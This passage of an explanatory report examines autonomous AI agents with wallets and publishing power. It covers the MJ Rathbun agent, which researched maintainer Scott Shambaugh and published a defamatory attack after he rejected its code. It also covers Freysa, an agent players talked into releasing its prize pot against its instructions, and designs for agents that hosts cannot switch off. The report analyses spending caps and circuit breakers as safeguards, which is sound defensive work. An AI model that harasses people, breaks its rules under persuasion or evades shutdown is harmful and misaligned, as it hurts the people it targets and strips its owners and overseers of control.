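Trusted hardware also has security weaknesses. The TEE.Fail attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host on a network like Phala's has. Spreading an agent over many independent hosts makes it harder to switch off but gives more strangers a chance to attack the hardware. Allen and colleagues add that users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's own private key. If somebody extracted an agent's wallet key, the ledger would show no sign of it until the money moved. The authorities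 might also use these weaknesses to seize the money of an agent they could not otherwise control.

Allen and colleagues describe a more deliberate safeguard, circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. Circuit breakers could limit the losses, whereas reputation systems react only after an agent has done harm.

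A circuit breaker could also ease the builders' conflict over kill switches. If the rule is part of the published code, anyone can use attestation to confirm that it is there, and no person has to hold the power to trigger it. How well this works depends heavily on the rule. Spore.fun's automatic switch responds to two weeks of falling market value, so it removes unpopular agents but would not stop a harmful one that kept its token's price up by lying.

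A designer who wants the agent to be unstoppable can leave out any such rule. To stop the agent, the hosts would then have to find its machines and switch them off faster than it could rent new ones.

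## An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer, and publishing that cannot be deleted

Switching an agent off does not remove what it has published. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. The post was on an ordinary website whose host could have deleted it, but agents can also publish on systems where no single host can delete a post.

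### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Other developers propose changes to it on GitHub. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes a surge of poor contributions written with coding agents. The maintainers responded by requiring that a human who understands the new code take part in submitting it.

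MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts. On 11 February, Shambaugh closed a change the agent had submitted to make part of the library faster. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report on the German technology site Heise, he explained that MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for humans. The task was meant for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

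The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused him of prejudice, blamed his decision on insecurity, and complained that he had rejected a 36% speedup after contributing a 25% speedup himself. The post mixed real details with invented ones. A day later the agent published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

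About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. The count is informal and comes from the target of the attack, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and apologised. The maintainers, meanwhile, decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone.

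### The search for the operator

Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

Shambaugh had little other information about who operated MJ Rathbun. Nobody has to register to run OpenClaw, and Moltbook, a social network for agents that MJ Rathbun had also used, required only an unverified X account. Shambaugh told Weiss in an interview in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that tracing the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and another to Google to identify its owner, and that even then it might fail.

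The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

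### Did a person order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He sets out the evidence for each possibility, but the percentages are his personal judgment.

The best evidence comes from the agent's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh compiled using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack 8 hours in. No person could have typed all of this. But the record covers only GitHub, and an operator would have needed just one private message to order the attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says that an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but its owner could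 also easily tell it to.

The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, makes the first possibility plausible. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to push back against bullies and to champion free speech. It contained nothing about attacking people, and one of its few prohibitions was against being an "asshole". An OpenClaw agent can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

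The operator may also have made up the whole account, since nobody has verified it. Somebody created a crypto token named RATHBUN within two hours of the story spreading widely, which could point to a profit motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely created it, as they did many of the tokens inspired by Truth Terminal's posts.

The operator's messages and the file's edit history would settle most of these questions, but neither is public. Even if the operator's account is true, they gave an agent a blog and told it to reply to people without asking first. They still bear some responsibility for the attack, though less than if they had ordered it.

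### GitHub could have deleted the post

Shambaugh argued that no central actor could shut such agents down, because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers. This is true of the software, but the agent published its blog through GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service, so GitHub could have removed the post without knowing who the operator was.

Hosts do use this power, sometimes clumsily. Squires (2022) complained in *GitHub suspending Russian accounts* that when GitHub suspended Russian developers' accounts that year, it also wiped their comments and unfinished contributions to other people's projects. In *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, Koebler (November 2026) reported on a man who says Meta closed his accounts because it had detected his AI agent.

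Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account so that the public would have a record of the incident. He also asked the operator to shut down the agent, which soon stopped posting.

### Four ways to publish without a single host

A web address points to a server, and whoever runs the server decides what readers find there. Content addressing instead names a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, so a reader can fetch the file from anyone who has a copy and check that it matches the hash.

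IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, is a network of computers that share files in this way. A file's name does not guarantee that any computer keeps a copy. Each computer routinely deletes files unless its owner pins them, which means marking them to keep. Companies sell pinning as a service and can stop at any time. A file is gone when the last computer with a copy deletes it. Many readers reach IPFS through gateways, which are ordinary websites that fetch files from the network. A gateway can refuse to show a file that other computers still have.

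Arweave is a blockchain for storing files. An uploader pays once, and most of the fee goes into a fund that pays miners over time to store the data. If storage costs c in the first year and the cost falls by a fraction d each year, storing a file forever costs c + c(1 − d) + c(1 − d)² + … = c/d. Arweave's designers assumed costs would fall by only 0.5% a year, so the uploader pays for about 200 years of storage at today's cost. The fund holds Arweave's own token, so a collapse in the token's price could empty it much sooner. A miner can refuse to store a file but cannot make other miners delete it.

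Nostr is a protocol for short messages. The author's program signs each message with a private key and sends it to relays, which are servers that anyone can run. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) explains that relays can store and forward a message but cannot forge one. Relays also do not copy messages to each other, so the author has to send a message to every relay that should carry it. If one relay drops the message, readers can get it from another. An author can ask relays to delete a message, but the relays may ignore the request.

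This makes Nostr hard to censor but also unreliable. According to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), two people can talk only if they share a relay, and nobody can predict who will see a message. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025) adds that relays are not always available, partly because of running costs, and that some charge a small fee to keep out fake accounts.

An author can also write text directly into a blockchain, for example by attaching it to an Ethereum transaction. Thousands of nodes then receive a copy. A node's owner may discard old history to save space, but the text disappears only if everyone who has a copy deletes it. Most people read the blockchain through websites called block explorers, which can hide the text but can't remove it from the blockchain.

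| System | Who can remove the text | Who can only hide it | Cost of one kilobyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPFS | Everyone with a copy, acting together | Gateways | $0.0000001 a month |
| Arweave | All the miners and others with a copy, acting together | Gateways | $0.00001, once |
| Nostr | All the relays and others with a copy, acting together | Reading apps, and any single relay | Nothing on a free relay |
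| Ethereum | In practice, nobody | Block explorers and other reading apps | $0.19, once |

These costs are only illustrative because token prices and network fees change constantly. The table is based on assumed prices of $0.10 per gigabyte per month for pinning and $10 per gigabyte for Arweave.

Under the rules Ethereum adopted in May 2025, publishing a kilobyte of English text uses 61,960 units of gas: 21,000 for the transaction and 40 for each of 1,024 bytes. At an ether price of $3,000, that costs $0.19 if the fee is one billionth of an ether per unit, and $1.86 if the fee is ten times higher. On Base, a cheaper network, it would probably cost well under a cent, since a kilobyte of text uses roughly as much gas there as an x402 payment.

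The text of MJ Rathbun's attack would take up about seven kilobytes. At the same assumed prices, the agent could have stored it on Ethereum for 92 cents or on Arweave for less than a hundredth of a cent. It could have paid for either from a crypto wallet, without an account at any company.

### Agents that already publish this way

Clawstr, a social network for agents, runs on Nostr. Its makers presented it as an alternative to Moltbook, which requires each agent to have a human owner with a linked X account. In the makers' announcement, *Clawstr*, Gleason writes that an agent generates its own key and starts posting. Gleason adds that agents are already using the site but does not say how many.

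Some of their messages are public. In one exchange, an agent named "TED - mike's Claw" welcomed a newcomer, and another agent, forgemaster, answered with what look like its private notes on how to write a good reply. This suggests nobody checked the message before it went out. The exchange does not show who set forgemaster up.

Autonomys' *Permanent On-chain Agents are the Future of Web3* describes another case, an agent called Argumint that debates people on X. The company, which sells permanent storage, says it records every exchange and all of the agent's reasoning on its own network. The record would therefore remain if X closed the account.

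None of the three has been shown to be independent of a human account holder. Argumint belongs to a company and posts from an X account, and TED's name suggests that its owner is called Mike. Forgemaster does not need a human's account to post on Nostr, but the person who runs its computer may still have its key. Soapbox, the group behind Clawstr, also recommends a service that runs agents in a company's cloud, where a host could again switch them off.

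Requiring a human account does not show how many people are involved either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Form Without Function* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which were linked to more than one, and concludes that Moltbook has no bot farms.

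That conclusion doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found signs that some people did. Of 18,651 owner accounts, 31% had no followers, and 31% of the first 22,020 agents had names that came in batches, including 167 variations on "coalition_node". Some owners without followers are surely just new to X, but it is hard to explain batches that large as the work of separate people.

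### Who benefits when nobody can delete

In April 2018, Chinese censors removed an open letter by Yue Xin, a student at Peking University who had asked the university for information about an old sexual assault case. Someone then attached the letter to an Ethereum transaction, where it remains. Chinese platforms could not delete that copy, although the authorities could block websites that displayed it.

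Courts can also suppress accurate reporting. An Indian court ordered Reuters to take down an investigation of Appin, a company that Reuters said had hacked people for paying clients. Techdirt refused demands to remove its own coverage, but said other publications had given in. Reuters eventually persuaded the court to reverse its order and restored the article, but the legal site Lawfare was still showing a redacted version of its own article two years later. If Reuters had stored a copy on Arweave, people could have read the investigation while the order was in force.

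Permanent storage also makes it harder to change a record without anyone noticing. A public edit history can do this without a blockchain. 404 Media used GitHub's edit history to show that the Trump administration was removing material from government web pages, though GitHub or the owner of the pages could have deleted that history.

The same protection applies to lies. In an ordinary libel case, a court can order a publisher to pay damages and take the statement down. The activist Robby Starbuck, for example, is suing Google over allegedly false statements that its AI tools produced about him (Calvert, 2026, *Defamation by AI Hallucination*). By contrast, someone defamed by an anonymous agent on Arweave might be unable to find a defendant or get the statement removed.

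Shambaugh doesn't think the post about him was libellous, because its false parts did him no serious harm. He worries more about agents that research many people and blackmail them. Permanent publishing would make a threat to publish more frightening, because the victim could not undo the publication. But once the material was out, the blackmailer would have less leverage, because no payment could get it taken down.

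Nobody knows how often agents harass people. In November 2026 the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples. Harmful posts by agents are common on Moltbook, where 10a Labs classed 18% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to steal passwords (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Moltbook can delete such posts for all its users at once, whereas on Clawstr each relay would have to delete them separately.

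People in the European Union can ask whoever controls their personal data to erase it, with exceptions such as freedom of expression. If an agent puts someone's home address on Ethereum, nobody can fully carry out that request. For records that only need protection from tampering, a common solution is to put only a hash on the ledger and keep the text somewhere it can be deleted. This doesn't protect data that is easy to guess, such as a phone number, because anyone could hash every possible number until one matched. Storing only a hash would not have helped Yue Xin, whose readers needed the letter itself.

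The case for permanent publishing is therefore strongest when a person has decided that a text must survive, and much weaker when an agent publishes without review. MJ Rathbun's operator could have taken the attack down after the apology but chose not to. If the attack had been published on Arweave, the operator could not have deleted it, even if they had wanted to. An operator could reduce this risk by letting an agent post freely on an ordinary blog but requiring human approval for anything permanent.

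Hiding a text may prevent most of the harm, since few people read Arweave or Ethereum without a gateway or block explorer. It would be less effective against software that reads the network directly. Shambaugh feared that an employer's AI would find the attack and report that he was prejudiced.

### What a ledger can prove about a text

If MJ Rathbun had published on Ethereum, the signature would prove that somebody or something with a particular private key had approved the text. The block's date would show that the text existed by then, but not when it was written. On Nostr, the author's program fills in the date, so it can be false. An IPFS name proves that the file is unchanged, but doesn't show who wrote it or when.

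A valid signature does not make a statement true. Blockchain developers use services called oracles to bring in outside information. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can prove which website a piece of data came from, but not that the website was right. An oracle could have certified that the attack on Shambaugh came from the agent's blog, but it could not have checked the post's claims about his motives.

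Readers also cannot determine from the ledger whether a machine wrote the text. A person can write a post and have an agent sign it, or sign a post that a model wrote. Even forgemaster's stray notes could come from a person imitating a language model.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined 181,946 agent accounts on Moltbook and used the gaps between posts to separate agents on a timer, whose gaps are nearly identical, from accounts that people operate in bursts. Shambaugh cited similar evidence, the agent's 59 hours of regular activity. But regular timing shows only that software sent the messages. A person can write the text in advance, or add random delays to hide the timer.

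Remote attestation could rule out that a human typed the attack and signed it with a copied key, but not that an operator told the program to write it.

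## Freysa, Lobstar Wilde and spending limits enforced by code

Payments on a public blockchain are as hard to take back as text published there. In November 2024, a stranger persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a pot of ether, to send them all of it. Lobstar Wilde, another agent, gave away a large holding of tokens by mistake in February 2026. Each model could move all its funds at once. A wallet can limit that power by checking every payment against rules that the model cannot change.

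### Freysa

Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages to an AI agent. Whoever persuaded the agent to release the pot would win it. The agent's instructions stated that sending the money meant failure, whatever anyone said, and that this rule could never change.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) gives the other rules. The first message cost $10, and each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to $4,500. Players paid in ether on the Base network, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. The 195 players made 482 attempts before one succeeded and won $47,316.05. Under these rules, the fees should have added only about $37,000 to the pot, so the rest must have come from elsewhere, such as starting money or a rise in ether's price.

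The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. At that price, a message was worth sending if the player had at least about a 1% chance of winning.

The organisers had put up the money as a prize, so nobody stole anything. The game was still a fair test of written instructions as a defence, because the model had a function for releasing the pot and only its instructions forbade using it. The instructions held in 481 of 482 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, attackers would have an even chance of at least one success after 347 attempts, and an 86% chance after 1,000. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, and most agents don't charge people to send them messages.

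Players also won the next two rounds, which paid $12,920.08 and $20,843.04. In the third round they had to get the agent to say "I love you", and the organisers kept its instructions hidden at first. A current model might withstand more attempts than one from 2024, but a single successful attempt could still take just as much money.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, the same software MJ Rathbun used. He gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply and directed trading fees to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

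In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash explains what went wrong. The agent's session crashed because a tool name in one of its messages exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but a crash does not trigger this step. Pash had to start a new session. The agent still had its files but not the old conversation, the only place that mentioned the gift of tokens.

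Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. From these it learned to give tokens away, but it didn't learn how many it already owned. When a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens it found there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the user's request. Pash says the agent understood the request but misread its own balance. The ledger confirms the transfer but can't show its cause, so this explanation rests on Pash's word. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention did bring in money. Pash says that trading fees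 had brought the wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

### What the tokens were worth

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at about $441,000. Pash gives $450,000, and the agent's post, quoted by ForkLog, gives $250,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, or 9% of SolanaFloor's figure.

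The gap arises because a large sale pushes down the price. Many tokens trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds both the token and money and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the simplest design, a pool with x tokens and y dollars pays yd/(x + d), before fees, to someone who sells d tokens, which would be worth yd/x at the starting price. Someone who sells ten times as many tokens as the pool holds therefore gets one eleventh of their value at the starting price, which is also about 9%. The actual sale may have gone through several pools, so this only illustrates the effect.

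The $40,000 is the best available measure of the loss, although Pash might have got more by selling slowly. He had paid nothing for most of the tokens. When SolanaFloor published its article, the same number of tokens had a nominal value of almost $550,000, but a quick sale would probably have brought in much less.

### Why neither payment could come back

Both transfers carried valid signatures, so the networks processed them like any others, and no validator could undo them once they were final. Freysa's pot was in ether, which no company can freeze. The recipient of the LOBSTAR tokens sold them within minutes, so freezing them would have hurt the buyers and left the recipient with the money. In both cases, only the recipient could have sent anything back.

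Allen and colleagues point out that nobody on a blockchain has a conventional platform's power to suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. Any protection therefore has to take effect before the payment goes through.

### A wallet that can refuse

An agent that can use the private key of an ordinary Ethereum account can spend everything in it, and the model may disregard an instruction to be careful.

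A smart-contract wallet holds the money in a contract, whose code decides which payments to accept. The owner keeps one key with full control and gives the agent a session key, a separate key with limited powers. The contract can then apply four rules to each payment that the agent signs:

| Rule | What the contract checks | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per period | Whether this payment would take the period's total over the limit | How fast money can leave |
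| Permitted recipients | Whether the recipient's address is on the owner's list | Who can receive it |
| Expiry date | Whether the session key is still valid | How long a forgotten or stolen key is useful |
| Revocation | Whether the owner has cancelled the session key | The damage after the owner notices a problem |

A payment goes through only if it passes all four checks. The contract receives the amount, address and time, but not the conversation that led to the payment, so a persuasive message has no effect on the checks.

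The most common design for such wallets on Ethereum is ERC-4337, a standard that developers proposed in 2021. It works without any change to Ethereum's own rules:

1. The agent writes a request called a UserOperation, which names the wallet and the payment it should make, and signs it with the session key.
2. A service called a bundler collects requests from many wallets and puts them into one ordinary transaction.
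3. The bundler sends this transaction to the EntryPoint, a contract that all these wallets share.
4. The EntryPoint asks each wallet to check its own request. The wallet's code verifies the signature and the session key's permissions.
5. If the request passes, the EntryPoint tells the wallet to carry it out. The wallet, or a sponsor, repays the bundler for the network fee.

The bundler can refuse a request but cannot alter it, much like a facilitator in x402. ERC-4337 leaves the rules to the wallet's developer, so such a wallet may have no spending cap. According to measurements cited in *Toward Web 4.0*, creating a basic ERC-4337 wallet uses 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. This costs $1.14 with ether at $3,000 and a fee of one billionth of an ether per unit.

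Since 2025, a change called EIP-7702 has also let an ordinary account adopt a contract's code. But the account's original private key still has full control of the account, so the limits work only if the agent has a session key and cannot access the original one. *Toward Web 4.0* cites Qi and colleagues, who found that combining the two standards allows attacks that neither allows alone.

Keeping the owner's key away from the agent is hard. An OpenClaw agent, for example, may be able to read a key stored in a file on the computer it operates. Jin and colleagues found that missing security controls were the problem developers reported most often in projects that combine agents with blockchains. Projects that fixed faulty permissions moved the power to sign into a separate component, or added permission checks and requests for confirmation. Across all types of problems, only 205 of 376 reports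 received a substantive response.

### Fifty dollars a day for a week

Suppose an owner puts $10,000 of USDC into a smart-contract wallet and gives an agent a session key that can spend $50 a day for seven days. On the first day, the agent reads a web page and is persuaded to send everything to a thief. The contract rejects the $10,000 payment. The agent then tries smaller amounts, and $50 gets through. If this happens every day until the key expires, the thief gets 7 × $50 = $350 and the owner keeps $9,650.

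An owner who notices on the third day and revokes the key loses at most $150. If the wallet also has a list of permitted recipients and the thief isn't on it, the thief gets nothing.

The $350 limit holds no matter how clever the thief is or how badly the model behaves. With the same daily cap, Freysa's pot would have taken 947 days to empty, giving the organisers plenty of time to notice.

A few details can break the arithmetic:

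- **Calendar days.** If the daily total resets at midnight and the owner creates the key at noon, seven full days touch eight calendar dates, so the agent can spend $400. The developer can prevent this by counting each day from the key's creation, or by adding a total cap of $350.
- **Approvals.** Most tokens let an owner approve another address to withdraw money later. If the wallet treats an approval as costing nothing, the agent could approve the thief for $10,000 on the first day, and the approval would outlast the session key. The wallet has to block approvals or count them towards the cap.
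- **Network fees.** The wallet repays the bundler for each request, so an agent stuck in a loop could waste money on fees unless they have a cap too.

x402 needs a slightly different arrangement, because the facilitator takes the signed authorisation directly to the USDC contract. That contract can ask a smart-contract wallet whether a signature is valid, but the wallet cannot update its running total while it answers. One solution is for the wallet to send $50 a day to an ordinary account that the agent uses for x402. At the average x402 price of 5.5 cents, this would pay for about 900 purchases a day.

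A cap would also have helped Lobstar Wilde. Solana does not use ERC-4337, but its programs can enforce similar rules. At SolanaFloor's valuation, the intended $300 gift came to about 35,000 tokens. A limit of 50,000 tokens a day would have allowed the gift and kept 99.9% of the holding in the wallet.

But Pash set up the wallet before LOBSTAR existed, and a limit on SOL alone would not have covered tokens that strangers sent later. A safer rule blocks the transfer of any token that the owner has not listed. The owner could instead set a single limit in dollars for all tokens, but the contract would need a reliable source of prices. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, a misconfigured price source cost Moonwell, a lending protocol, $1.78 million.

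### What a cap cannot do

A spending cap limits how much an agent can waste but doesn't make its purchases more sensible. An agent capped at $50 a day could spend it all on worthless data for a week without breaking the rules. Lobstar Wilde's intended gift of $300 to a stranger with an unlikely story would also have passed a $500 cap. A list of permitted recipients blocks payments to strangers, but a seller on the list can still deliver something worthless. Signed purchase mandates are meant to record what the owner wanted, which a limit on amounts cannot do.

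The owner also has to choose the spending cap. A low cap may prevent the agent from making a purchase it was set up to make, while a high one permits a larger loss. Asking a person to approve payments above a threshold is a compromise, but the agent then has to wait for an answer, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully.

The rules also apply to a single wallet, and its owner can create any number of others. A hundred wallets, each capped at $50 a day, could lose $35,000 in a week. The agent can generate new keys too, so if it may pay anyone, it could send $50 a day to an account of its own that has no limits. A cap therefore helps an owner who wants to restrain an agent, but it does little to protect the public from an owner who doesn't. A regulator could require caps in wallets sold by identifiable companies, but could not stop someone from generating an ordinary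 key.

### Limits set beforehand and circuit breakers

Allen and colleagues divide safeguards by when they take effect. Spending caps and limits on the number of transactions restrict an agent before it acts. Circuit breakers suspend its permissions afterwards if something looks wrong. Allen and colleagues compare them to the trading halts stock exchanges impose when prices swing too far.

The difference matters most when a loss happens in a single step. Freysa and Lobstar Wilde each sent everything in one transfer. A circuit breaker that examined completed payments would have suspended them only after the money was gone, whereas a cap would have blocked all or most of each transfer.

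A circuit breaker can reduce a loss that builds up over several payments. Suppose the agent with $50 a day usually spends about $3, can pay no more than $5 at a time, and loses its permissions once it has spent more than $10 within an hour. A thief who spends as fast as possible gets at most $15, because the payment that takes the total past $10 can add no more than $5. But a thief who takes only $10 an hour never trips the breaker and can still reach $50 a day. The breaker therefore limits the damage from sudden failures, while the daily cap guarantees the $350 maximum.

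Circuit breakers can also trip when the agent has done nothing wrong. An honest agent may have an unusually busy hour, or a hostile stranger might trip the breaker to disable a competitor's agent. Someone then has to restore the permissions. The owner of an ordinary wallet can do this, but an agent whose keys no person holds might be left with money it cannot use.

Allen and colleagues leave open which kinds of safety rule a blockchain can enforce on an agent. Rules about amounts and timing are easy to enforce because the ledger records both. It is harder to detect when an agent departs from its declared behaviour, because a payment for stolen passwords may look like a payment for weather data.

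### Flaws in the wallet's own code

All these protections depend on the contract doing what its developer intended. If its code has a flaw that lets anyone bypass the checks, the whole $10,000 is at risk instead of $350. AI has made such flaws cheaper to exploit.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorised solutions, they separately tested the models on contracts attacked after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced attacks on these contracts worth $4.6 million in simulation.

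Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 71.0% of the attack tasks in a test with 117 known flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview beat every other model tested on an updated SCONE-bench.

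OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four of the flaws labelled as severe in EVMbench could not be exploited in practice. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) object that the benchmark covers too few combinations of models and tools and takes its flaws from auditing contests. OpenAI acknowledges that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to attack.

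*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using 541 real attacks and copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time. The best agent scored 37.5% at finding flaws. In the attack task, the best agent took on average 43.7% of what the real attackers had taken. It made $57.4 million in simulated profits over 200 cases, at a total cost of $478, or $2.39 per case. But Huang and colleagues told the agents in this task which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had, so the score does not measure whether an agent could find a target by itself. In the repair task, the best agents fixed just under a quarter of the contracts without breaking legitimate uses.

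Most of these contracts were trading and lending systems, which are much more complicated than a wallet with a spending cap. More than half of the flaws were faulty accounting or prices that an attacker could manipulate. A simple wallet that pays only in USDC needs no price data and little accounting. Another 18% were failures to control who could use a function, and 17% were failures to check a function's input. A wallet could easily have either flaw. A missing input check in a token called SafeMoon let an attacker destroy other people's tokens and make $8.6 million.

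The owner can have the code audited before using it, and AI agents can help. Peng and colleagues see them as a first filter for human auditors, not a replacement. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a test in which the audit firm Dedaub gave agents the code from eight of its past audits. The agents missed some of the problems its staff had found. Dedaub benefits from that result because it sells human audits, but the low detection scores in CyberChainBench are consistent with it.

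If a flaw turns up after launch, the owner may not be able to repair it. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, 388 had no way to replace their code. An owner can choose a wallet with replaceable code, but whoever controls the updates could then remove the spending cap. If the code can't be replaced, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before an attacker finds the flaw.

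## Ooki DAO, Tornado Cash and software said to have no operator

Code that nobody can change raises a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a court needs somebody to hold responsible. Two American disputes from before the spread of AI agents tested this. In the Ooki DAO case, a court held a group of token holders liable for a trading service whose founders had given up control. In the Tornado Cash case, an appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not block programs that nobody controls.

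### How Ooki's founders gave away the keys

From June 2019 the company bZeroX ran a trading service built from smart contracts on Ethereum. Its customers bet with borrowed money on whether one cryptocurrency would rise against another. For example, a trader could put up ether as security and take a position that gained five times as much as ether. In the United States only a registered exchange may offer such bets to the general public. bZeroX had not registered, and it advertised that it did not check its customers' identities.

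The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, later investigated. Its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* describes how the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled the service through "administrator keys" that let them change the contracts' code, pause trading and move the funds held in the contracts. They used the keys several times to pause trading after thefts. By August 2021 the company had collected about $550,000 in fees.

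On 23 August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), here a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens. A token holder could propose a change on an online forum, test its support in a non-binding vote, and then call a binding vote on the blockchain. Holders voted this way to approve a budget, compensate members who had lost money in a theft, and rename the group Ooki DAO. The trading service continued as before. Kistner had explained the plan on a public call, saying that when regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

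On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner, who agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO the same day.

### Serving papers through a chat box

A court can't proceed against a defendant who has not been given the legal papers, and Ooki DAO had no address or officers. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum, where somebody soon began discussing how to respond to the lawsuit. The federal judge, Orrick (2022), approved this method in a one-page order.

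Four groups from the crypto industry, including the investment firm a16z, asked the judge to reconsider. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. The Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected the comparison. The judge reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could also sue the group that used the same keys afterwards.

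The CFTC had served the DAO through its online chat box. At a hearing in December, the agency disclosed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and the judge ordered it to serve them too. The ruling is therefore less help to someone suing a group with no known members.

The judge treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which in California means two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose without forming a company. He found that the token holders had consented by keeping tokens that gave them a say, and that their purpose was to govern the DAO. The industry groups argued that this purpose was not lawful, and cited rulings that street gangs are not associations. But running an exchange is legal if it follows the rules, and the CFTC had not alleged that Ooki existed to break them. California courts also consider whether fairness requires them to recognise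 the group. The judge found that it did, because the service was unregistered "and someone must be responsible".

### Does voting make someone liable?

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) defined the association as the token holders who had voted. The judge wrote that holders who never vote seem to belong too, because the point of having a token is to be able to vote.

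Members of a profit-making association can be personally liable for its debts, as partners in a business are. The CFTC used that doctrine against Bean and Kistner. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* describes a private suit in which another California court accepted, at an early stage, that anyone who held a DAO's token at the relevant time could be liable for harm the DAO caused. That liability could far exceed the value of their tokens.

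CFTC Commissioner Mersinger (2022) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*. She imagined two token holders and a single vote on something unrelated to the law. Under the CFTC's approach, only the one who voted would be liable for all the DAO's violations. Such a rule discourages people from voting, even for a proposal to obey the law. She added that the CFTC had based the doctrine on two contract disputes and a claim for a broken leg, all between private parties.

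Mersinger wanted to hold Bean and Kistner liable for aiding and abetting instead. That requires a violation, knowledge of the wrongdoing, and intentional help. She thought the case against the founders met all three requirements. Her approach is fairer to ordinary token holders because it depends on what a person knew and did. It would also have left the CFTC's suit against the DAO intact.

### The default judgment

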